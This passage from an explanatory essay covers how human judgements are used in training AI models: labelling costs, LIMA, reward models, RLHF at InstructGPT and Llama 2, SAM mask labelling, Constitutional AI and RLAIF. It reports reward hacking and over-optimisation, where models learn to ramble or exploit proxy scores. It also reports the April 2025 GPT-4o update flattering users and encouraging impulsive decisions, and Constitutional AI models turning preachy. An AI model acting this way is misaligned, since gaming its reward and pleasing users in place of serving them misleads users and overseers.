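For comparison, Scale AI, which sells labelled data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Glancing at every picture in LAION-5B would cost less than a twentieth of that. Briefly describing each picture would cost more than Scale AI's whole revenue, and reading DeepSeek's text would cost over twenty times that revenue.

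The richest companies could perhaps find a billion dollars for the descriptions, but they would also have to find and train the people to write them. In the video project, the captioning itself was cheap. About 4,000 clips at 15 minutes each are 1,000 hours of work, or half a person-year, and the base pay for captioning and review comes to about $18,000. Cen and colleagues stopped at that number of clips mainly because each new annotator needed between one and a half and three months of paid training. They recruited people with experience in fields such as film-making and game design and gave them several exams. Of more than 600 applicants, about 20 went on to write captions. At that rate, a staff of 49,000 would require about 1.5 million applicants. A project that needed only plain descriptions of photographs could be less strict, but it would then get more captions like the one about the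 circular tower.

So people could glance at every image, at considerable cost, but describing every image or reading every text is not a practical option.

Developers nevertheless buy a lot of human work. Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 this work cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for training leading models. They added up revenue estimates for labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and divided the total by the reported computing costs of six models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The ratio is probably too high, because a labelling company's revenue can include work for customers who trained none of the six models, and the computing costs cover only the final training runs, not the data centres or any earlier research.

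Zhu and Kang also compare the cost of computing with the cost of human-made examples for two models, assuming that each example costs $100. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million if people had made them at that price. MiniMax is not known to have spent that much on them. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, Zhu and Kang put the computing at $360 and the 600 examples at $60,000. They point out that even at $10 each, the examples would cost more than the computing for both models.

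These estimates are evidence against the premise that human labour is unaffordable, at least for the hundreds of thousands of examples in post-training. They also show why a developer would want to replace that labour, since a person's judgement can cost far more than the computing that uses it.

### Scores that the run has to wait for

In reinforcement learning, the number of judgements can be quite manageable. If each gradient step uses 500 problems with 16 attempts at each, a person would have to judge 8,000 attempts per step. At five minutes per attempt, that would take 667 hours. Over 1,000 steps, the total is about 330 person-years, a fifth of the time needed to glance at LAION-5B.

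Nobody can do this work in advance. The attempts for the second step come from a model that the first step has changed, so they do not exist until people have scored the first 8,000. If 1,000 people are on duty around the clock, which requires more than 4,000 employees, they finish each batch in 40 minutes, and the waits add up to about 28 days over the whole run. If the attempts are long programs or proofs that take half an hour each to judge, the total wait grows to more than five months. Most of the GPUs would be idle during that time.

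The engineers could let the model continue with new problems while people judge the old attempts, but the scores would then apply to an earlier version of the model. A delay of a few steps may do little harm, but after several hundred steps the model may no longer make the mistakes that people are marking.

People can still do part of the work before the run. They can write the correct answer to a problem once, and software can compare thousands of attempts with it. They can also judge a sample of answers to train a reward model. DeepSeek trained separate versions of its model for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used reward models designed for what counts as success in each area. The premise about waiting therefore rules out having a person grade every attempt, but people can decide what the grader should reward.

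### A thousand examples

The strongest evidence that some training needs few judgements comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues took a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model from Meta and trained it further on exactly 1,000 requests with good answers. They used no reinforcement learning. The examples totalled about 750,000 tokens, which one person could read in a week.

To test the result, the researchers gave 300 new requests to LIMA and several other models, and asked crowd workers which answers they preferred. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than DaVinci003's in 65 per cent. DaVinci003 is a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT line, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to do better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.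 Such comparisons are partly a matter of taste. Two crowd workers who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 82 per cent of the time.

Better examples and more varied questions improved a smaller model, but adding more examples of the same kind did little. When the team trained it on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, it scored half a point higher, on a scale of one to six, with answers that had passed their quality filters than with unfiltered ones.

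Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small set of examples is enough to teach it what style to answer in. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, LIMA shows that a little human work can greatly change how a model answers after it has learned from trillions of tokens of text that nobody judged, but not that a thousand examples can replace that pretraining.

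Software helped choose even the thousand examples. It picked 600 of them from Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow. The rules for Stack Exchange answers included a user score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. The team chose another 150 from Reddit by hand, because the most popular answers there tend to be jokes, and took 50 from an existing set of tasks. They wrote the last 200 answers themselves and found the work "laborious".

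The small set also did not reliably teach the model to respond safely. It included 13 requests that the model should fully or partly refuse. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with a malicious purpose. It was more likely to fail when that purpose was implied rather than stated.

Reasoning may be another exception. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews later studies that compared models before and after they had learned to chat. They found that much of the difference lay in a small group of stylistic words, which fits the LIMA result. But the paper argues that the ability to reason may involve more than style. If so, a thousand examples could teach a model to sound like a good mathematician without making it good at mathematics.

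### Choosing what people should judge

Developers can also use software to choose which examples people label. In active learning, they first train a model on a few labels. Software then picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would improve the model most. If a spam filter gives one email a 99 per cent chance of being spam and another a 52 per cent chance, a person should label the second. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how developers combine this with automatic labels by also training the model on its own confident predictions as if they were correct.

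This saves work, but if the filter gives a wrong answer with 99 per cent confidence, the email never reaches a person and the mistake becomes a label. Developers can reduce the risk by also picking examples unlike those already labelled, and by testing the model on a separate set that people have checked.

Makrehchi uses the term "label amplifiers" for models that spread a small number of human judgements over a large collection. In the video project, for example, a model trained on captions that people had corrected could then describe a much larger collection of about 150,000 professional videos. At 15 minutes per video, people would have needed about 19 years to write these descriptions. A video generator trained on the new captions followed detailed instructions better than one trained on captions from the original model.

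The quality of the human work made a large difference. Cen and colleagues had a second person check every correction. The model picked the better of two captions 73 per cent of the time when trained on the unchecked corrections, and 90 per cent when trained on the checked ones. They had few enough clips to check each one twice, which would be infeasible with billions.

So it is false that every example needs a judgement. One might go further and ask whether, with enough computing power, any example does. Makrehchi considers an extreme version of this idea. Suppose there is a small set of labelled examples and a large set of n unlabelled ones, each of which belongs to one of two classes. Software guesses labels for the large set, trains a model on them and tests it on the small set. It repeats this for every possible combination of labels and keeps the best. The number of combinations is

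2ⁿ

which is already about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 examples. A computer that is a billion times faster can handle only 30 more examples in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

This shows that trying every combination is hopeless, but nobody trains models that way. Practical methods use patterns in the data, such as the tendency of similar emails to belong to the same class, and Makrehchi accepts that such structure changes the calculation. His better argument is that labels express what people want. A collection of animal photographs can be sorted by species or by whether the animal looks ill. Both ways of sorting fit the pictures, and no amount of computing will reveal which one a vet needs. A person has to set the purpose by naming the classes, labelling a few examples or writing an instruction, and a model can then produce more labels.

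People also chose the goal of pretraining, which is to predict the next token, although pretraining needs no labellers. That goal does not require a model to answer questions politely or to refuse a dangerous request. LIMA's thousand examples supplied some of this missing behaviour.

### Answers that nobody can judge

A small set of judgements is useful only if the judgements are right. The crowd workers in the video project could see the clips but did not know the terms for what they saw. Training could fix that, but a lack of knowledge is harder to fix when a task requires more than any one person knows.

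*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a partial solution for questions that span several fields. An expert who does not know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but be certain that it is not a heart disease.

Their method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and an expert for each option. For every question, software picks one of the experts at random and asks whether his or her option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. For the questions with a "no", the software measures q, the share in which the model avoided the option that the expert ruled out. The model's accuracy, A, is then approximately

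A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. A wrong answer can be any of three options, and about a third of the time it is the one that was ruled out. So if the model chose a ruled-out option in 10 per cent of cases, it was probably wrong in 30 per cent.

Each "no" contains less information than a correct answer, so more of them are necessary. To replace N ordinary labels with equal precision, the method needs

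N × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

of them. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options, 100 ordinary labels correspond to about 386 "no" labels. At 50 per cent accuracy, they correspond to 500. The method makes some impossible judgements possible, but at four or five times the number of labels, and from specialists rather than crowd workers.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to choose between designs for AI agents, so such labels can help improve a system as well as test it. But the method works only if there is a list of options, one of them is right, and each falls within some expert's field. A diagnosis can meet these conditions, but a new mathematical proof or a large computer program usually does not come with a list of wrong alternatives to rule out. A reviewer who finds no mistake in such a proof or program has not shown that it is correct.

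### The claim that survives

Some manual work is practical in training large models. Companies pay for a lot of it, and a thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour more than fifty thousand poor ones. But people cannot change the parameters by hand, read all the text, or score every attempt in a long reinforcement learning run without delaying it. They could glance at each picture in a large collection, but that would answer only very simple questions.

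The claim is defensible if it means that people cannot judge every example. They can still judge a small share, and they have to decide what the training is for. When no expert can assess the output, people may not be able to judge even that small share, and hiring more of them would not help. For other output, the result depends on how well software applies a few human judgements to the millions of cases no one has seen.

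## Reward models, which extend a sample of human judgements

People compare pairs of answers, and software trains a reward model on their choices. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scores answers that the language model writes and that nobody has read. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for each possible next token, it outputs one number, the score, for a whole answer. The raters do not supply such numbers. They only say which of two answers to the same request they prefer, so the software needs a formula that connects preferences with scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the standard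 choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is 0.45, and the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. A gradient step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The push is more than twice as strong when the rater chose B, because the model had assigned that choice a lower probability.

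Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69. The formula also puts all answers to a request on a single scale. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit is two equal scores, which is also the best fit if no rater has a preference.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts away from its starting point:

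reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives the answer, p_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a number that engineers choose. Suppose the answer that scored 1.2 has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with β at 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × 6.9, or 0.14, and the reward is 1.06. In an answer of 100 tokens, raising the probability of each token by only 7 per cent makes the whole answer about 1,000 times as likely. The logarithm of p_new/p_start, averaged over the new model's answers, is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point.

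The penalty is there because the raters compared answers from earlier versions of the model. The further the model moves from those versions, the less its answers resemble the ones they compared.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 requests, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties.

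The resulting reward model had 6 billion parameters. In each reinforcement learning run it scored 256,000 answers, in 500 batches of 512. The contractors had already ranked a similar number, between 133,000 and 299,000. If scoring an answer takes five minutes, the 40 contractors could have scored a batch in 64 minutes and the whole run in 533 hours, or about 13 working weeks. People could therefore have done the scoring by hand, but the reward model was faster, and OpenAI could use it again for further runs, including those for all three sizes of InstructGPT.

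The reward model also matched contractors' choices about as often as two contractors agreed with each other, which was about 73 per cent of the time. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models trained on four groups matched those groups' choices 72 per cent of the time and the fifth group's choices 70 per cent of the time. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of cases, although some of this gain came from an earlier stage of training on answers that contractors had written.

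Meta collected more comparisons for its chat model a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 of them, gathered in weekly batches. The raters wrote a request, chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was. Meta built these marks into the loss, so that a clear preference called for a larger gap between the two scores. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. Tested on comparisons held back from training, each model's accuracy depended heavily on how clear the preference was:

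| How the rater described the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the overall figures are low. Meta argues that the clear cases matter most for improving the model, and the reward models did much better on those.

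The main reinforcement learning runs for Llama 2 had 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers per run. This is far fewer than the 2.8 million answers in Meta's comparisons. A round on the largest model took about five and a half minutes. Meta also used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each request and the software trains it on the one with the highest score. The total number of answers scored for this method is unknown, but a hundred answers to each of 10,000 requests would make a million.

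These two projects therefore don't closely match the common picture of a few thousand judgements growing into millions of scores. A recent experiment by Aouad and colleagues matches it better. They trained reward models on as few as 600 comparisons and had each one score about a million answers, though the comparisons came from another model, not people.

Developers still use human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of them covering a range of tasks and languages, and it cites newer reward models that critique an answer as well as scoring it. But a single reward model is now often only part of the grader. DeepSeek, as mentioned above, designs separate reward models for different areas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's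 published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Engineers give each signal a weight, but OpenAI does not publish the weights or the number of human comparisons behind the signals.

### People see the comparisons, not the scores

People control this process mainly through the raters' instructions. When contractors ranked answers to train InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the team really cared about. The reward model had therefore been trained on rankings that reflected different priorities from the tests. Ouyang and colleagues say they postponed the harder question of when a model should refuse a request.

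Engineers also decide which comparisons to use. Meta left out every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that safer answers are better. With this one decision, Meta applied a judgement about values to the whole collection.

People can check all of this. They can reread a comparison, ask a second rater or rewrite an unclear instruction. OpenAI's researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. But nobody checks during a run that an answer deserves a score of 1.2, because that would bring back the work the reward model was meant to save.

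Meta's software normally used the helpfulness score, but it switched to the safety score if the safety score was below 0.15 or the request was tagged as risky. In tests, 89 per cent of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe answers. Engineers knew and accepted this rate, but they did not know which unsafe answers the threshold missed in a given run.

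### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reinforcement learning makes errors like these more harmful, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, including those that the reward model overrates. For example, if the answers that raters preferred were usually the longer ones, the reward model may give high scores to anything long, and the language model will learn to ramble. OpenAI's researchers saw this happen in experiments with InstructGPT. It is a form of reward hacking, and researchers call it over-optimisation when further training against the score makes the answers worse.

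Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing how good the answers really are at every stage of training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

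They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gold = d × (a − b × d)

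reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a describes the early gain and b the later damage. Both numbers depend on the proxy. To see what the first formula means, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 6 answers corresponds to a d of 1 and gives a gold score of 0.75. The best of about 150 gives a d of 2 and a gold score of 1, which is the peak. The best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3, and the gold score is back at 0.75. All the extra searching has gone into finding answers that the proxy overrates.

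The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

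The drift penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. An engineer could have had the same effect by stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Meta found the penalty useful for Llama 2, both for keeping training stable and for reducing reward hacking.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. Meta similarly collected new comparisons for each version of its model, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the answers change. As a check, it also scored its models with a second reward model trained on more general data, and had three people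 rate a set of answers. It saw no sign that the score was diverging from human opinion, and suspected that the repeated updates helped.

Aouad and colleagues ask how many comparisons it takes to go further safely. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of a large number of random answers is only slightly better than the best of half as many. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. If K is large enough, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

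They tested this with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold grader and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment can't really distinguish between the two. Improvement in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57 per cent, which rules it out. Growth was also slow when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

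This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by hiring more raters, but the evidence is limited. No people took part, and the software selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a model on the scores. Both studies also treat the gold grader as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that raters can choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and their experiment cannot measure that error.

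### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An error of that kind reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

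OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, briefly explains that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account, published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on replies.

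Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because clicks can favour agreeable answers. It has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

The two accounts do not quite match. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of OpenAI's training, while the second says that this update introduced an additional signal based on that feedback. Ryan Lowe, one of the lead researchers on InstructGPT, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never trained on such feedback before. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called using such data "risky" and doubted that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

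OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. This test was a weak check on the new reward signal, because the measures OpenAI uses in A/B tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that had learned to win clicks by agreeing with people would do well on both the reward signal and the test.

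The people who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model before its release, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's managers weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update, which the company later said was "the wrong call".

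OpenAI watched the first two days of use, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Better reward modelling would not have prevented this, because the clicks themselves were a poor measure of a good answer. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxy failed because it predicted the gold grader badly. Here, a signal that predicted the clicks perfectly would have had the same fault as the clicks, and collecting more of them would not have helped. Someone had to read the replies to notice that users were approving of ones that were bad for them.

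OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let some users try new versions early, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a release. It also committed to acting on its testers' impressions even when the A/B tests look good.

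## Labels and scores written by other models

A model can also make the comparisons from which a reward model learns. AI feedback is the general name for labels or scores that a model writes in place of a person. It started as a substitute for human preferences between answers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and later spread to testing models and to scoring answers that no fixed check can grade. The term covers several practices, which leave people different amounts of work:

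| Form | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | Supplies its own predictions as labels | Label a first set of examples |
| Corrected proposals | Drafts a label | Accept, reject or repair each draft |
| Synthetic captions | Describes a picture or video | Write the instructions, and sometimes correct a sample |
| Preferences under written principles | Picks the better of two answers | Write the principles |
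| Rubric scores | Checks an answer against a list of criteria | Write the list, or the instructions for writing it |

FineWeb-Edu used a rubric to score web pages for educational value. Only the corrected proposals count as manual labels here, because a person examines each one.

### Segment Anything

A mask marks the pixels of a picture that belong to one object. The web has many captions but few masks, so Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues had to make their own for *Segment Anything* (2023). They built a model called SAM, which masks whatever object a user clicks on, and used it to produce its own training data in three stages.

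In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on objects, SAM drew the masks, and the annotators corrected them with a brush and an eraser. The team had first trained SAM on public datasets, and they retrained it six times on the new masks. As it improved, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. The annotators finished 4.3 million masks on 120,000 pictures.

The annotators had begun with the most prominent objects in each picture. In the second stage, software filled in the masks it was confident about, and the annotators added the objects it had missed. These objects were harder to mask, and the time per mask went back up to 34 seconds. This stage added 5.9 million masks on 180,000 pictures.

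In the third stage, software drew all the masks. It placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each picture, and SAM produced several masks for each point, since a point on a wheel can mean the wheel or the whole car. The software kept a mask if SAM estimated that it was accurate and if its outline hardly moved when the threshold for including a pixel changed slightly. It then removed duplicates. This left 1.1 billion masks on 11 million pictures. People had worked on less than 1 per cent of the masks in the whole project.

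Even with SAM's help, annotators taking 14 seconds per mask would need about 2,100 person-years to make 1.1 billion masks. Judging by the average times, the annotators spent between 36 and 48 person-years on the first two stages.

To check the automatic masks, the team had annotators improve every mask in 500 random pictures, about 50,000 in all, and compared the versions before and after. They measured agreement as the area that two masks share, divided by the area that they cover together. It was above 90 per cent for 94 per cent of the masks. Earlier studies had found that two people who outline the same object typically reach 85 to 91 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic masks, because the annotators started from SAM's outline and could leave it alone if it looked acceptable, whereas two people who draw separately will always differ a little. A more useful result is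 that a model trained only on the automatic masks did nearly as well as one trained on all the masks.

### Models that check the masks

SAM's masks have no names, so a mask can be right without anyone deciding what the object is. SAM 3 has the harder task of finding everything in a picture that matches a phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Even a perfectly drawn mask is wrong if it surrounds a van, and a set of good masks is wrong if it leaves out a bus.

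For this task, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) divided the labelling into small steps in *SAM 3*. One model proposes phrases for a picture, and another draws the masks. The first check is whether each mask is good and fits the phrase, and the second is whether every object that fits the phrase has a mask. If any object lacks one, a person repairs the masks.

At first people did both checks, for 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase. The team then used their decisions to train Meta's Llama 3.2 to do the checking. Carion and colleagues report that these model verifiers did about as well as human ones, or better. They also timed four ways of labelling the same pictures of food and drink, a subject on which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained:

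| Method | Average time per picture and phrase |
|---|---|
| A person draws the masks from scratch | 90 seconds |
| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 86 seconds |
| People do both checks and the repairs | 50 seconds |
| Models do both checks and people do the repairs | 23 seconds |

Giving people a draft saved almost no time. Most of the time the full system saved was on phrases for things that were not in the picture, and these phrases made up 88.5 per cent of the data. A person working alone needed 71 seconds for such a phrase, and the full system cut this to 6 seconds. When the object was present, the time fell from 236 seconds to 152.

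In another experiment, the team compared three training sets on food and drink: one with SAM 3's unchecked masks (pseudo-labels), one checked by models, and one checked and repaired by people. The pseudo-labels helped only a little. The model-checked set was slightly worse than the human-checked one at first and caught up as the data grew, but only when older, high-quality data made up half of the training mix. Without the older data, the gap between these two sets was larger, mainly because nobody had added the objects missing from the model-checked set.

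The team also produced 1.4 billion masks with no human involvement. It used them early in SAM 3's training but not in the final round of training on pictures, which used only the best data.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, has a model decide whether an answer is harmful. That decision depends partly on values, unlike whether a mask fits a bus, which is a question of fact. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles to guide the model's decisions. One of them asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

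The method starts with a model that human feedback has trained to be helpful and nothing else, so it usually goes along with harmful requests. In the first stage it corrects itself:

1. The model receives a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, for example for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app for the purpose.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that using the neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy and may be illegal.
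3. The model rewrites the answer and now advises against the idea.
4. The software repeats the criticism and the rewriting until there are four revisions, each time with a newly drawn principle.
5. A pretrained model trains on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, a feedback model replaces the human rater. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. The feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and chooses between them. The label is the probability it gives each answer, such as 0.7 and 0.3, rather than just the winner. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human feedback.

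The team also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 100 per cent, and training on them led to more extreme answers. Limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results.

People still supplied much of the data and wrote the principles. The reward model learned from 182,831 machine-made comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335. The principles are rules of the kind discussed earlier, and their authors never saw most of the cases the software applied them to. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way, for research.

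In tests, crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and similarly helpful. Part of the difference in harmfulness is due to a change in instructions. The workers in the tests were told to prefer answers that explain their objection over answers that just evade the question. The people who labelled the older data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion.

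The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. After too much training, the models became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful requests. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would have had to give the raters new instructions and run another round of labelling.

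### AI and human feedback compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, once with the original human preferences and once with preferences from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. People then judged the results without knowing which model had written them. For the first two tasks, the table shows how often they preferred the trained model to the one it started from. For the third, it shows the share of answers they considered harmless, which was 64 per cent before training.

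| Task | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the trained summaries to 61 per cent with human feedback and 59 per cent with AI feedback. Length therefore accounted for much of the apparent improvement, but the two methods were still about equal.

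Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person, based on the 2023 list prices of GPT-4 and Google's labelling service. At those prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary data would cost about $5,500 with a model and about $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up either system and of training the raters.

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human preference on 78 per cent of the summary pairs where the human rater was very sure. Two people agree on 73 to 77 per cent of the pairs in that collection, but the pairs used for the model's figure were presumably easier, so the two figures are not directly comparable. With the best instructions the team found, agreement was 69 per cent for helpfulness and 72 per cent for harmlessness.

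A reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences was a poor guide to how useful it was for training a language model. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human preferences 68 per cent of the time and the one trained on human labels 76 per cent, yet the language models they were used to train were equally good. In a single comparison of two sets of instructions for the labeller, the labels that agreed more with people (78 per cent against 76) led to summaries that raters preferred 59 per cent of the time, even though the reward model trained on those labels was worse at predicting human preferences.

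In a variant of the experiment, the small model graded answers from 1 to 10 itself during training, with no reward model. On the helpfulness task, the grader and the model in training started with exactly the same parameters, and people still preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time. This probably worked because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. The result weakens the objection from ImageNet's organisers that machine-made labels can be no better than the machine. The objection still has some force, because small models are worse judges. On summaries, PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time.

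These results don't show that a model can replace a specialist, because the raters were judging chat answers and summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. They also saw no improvement when they simply added AI labels to the human ones. A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes newer methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones and can recover human preferences under certain assumptions.

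### Scoring against a rubric

Asking which of two answers is better leaves the judge to decide what "better" means. A rubric divides the question into criteria, each with a weight. If cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about medication scores 6/9, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the same formula covers, as a special case, a single criterion that software can check exactly, such as whether the final number is right.

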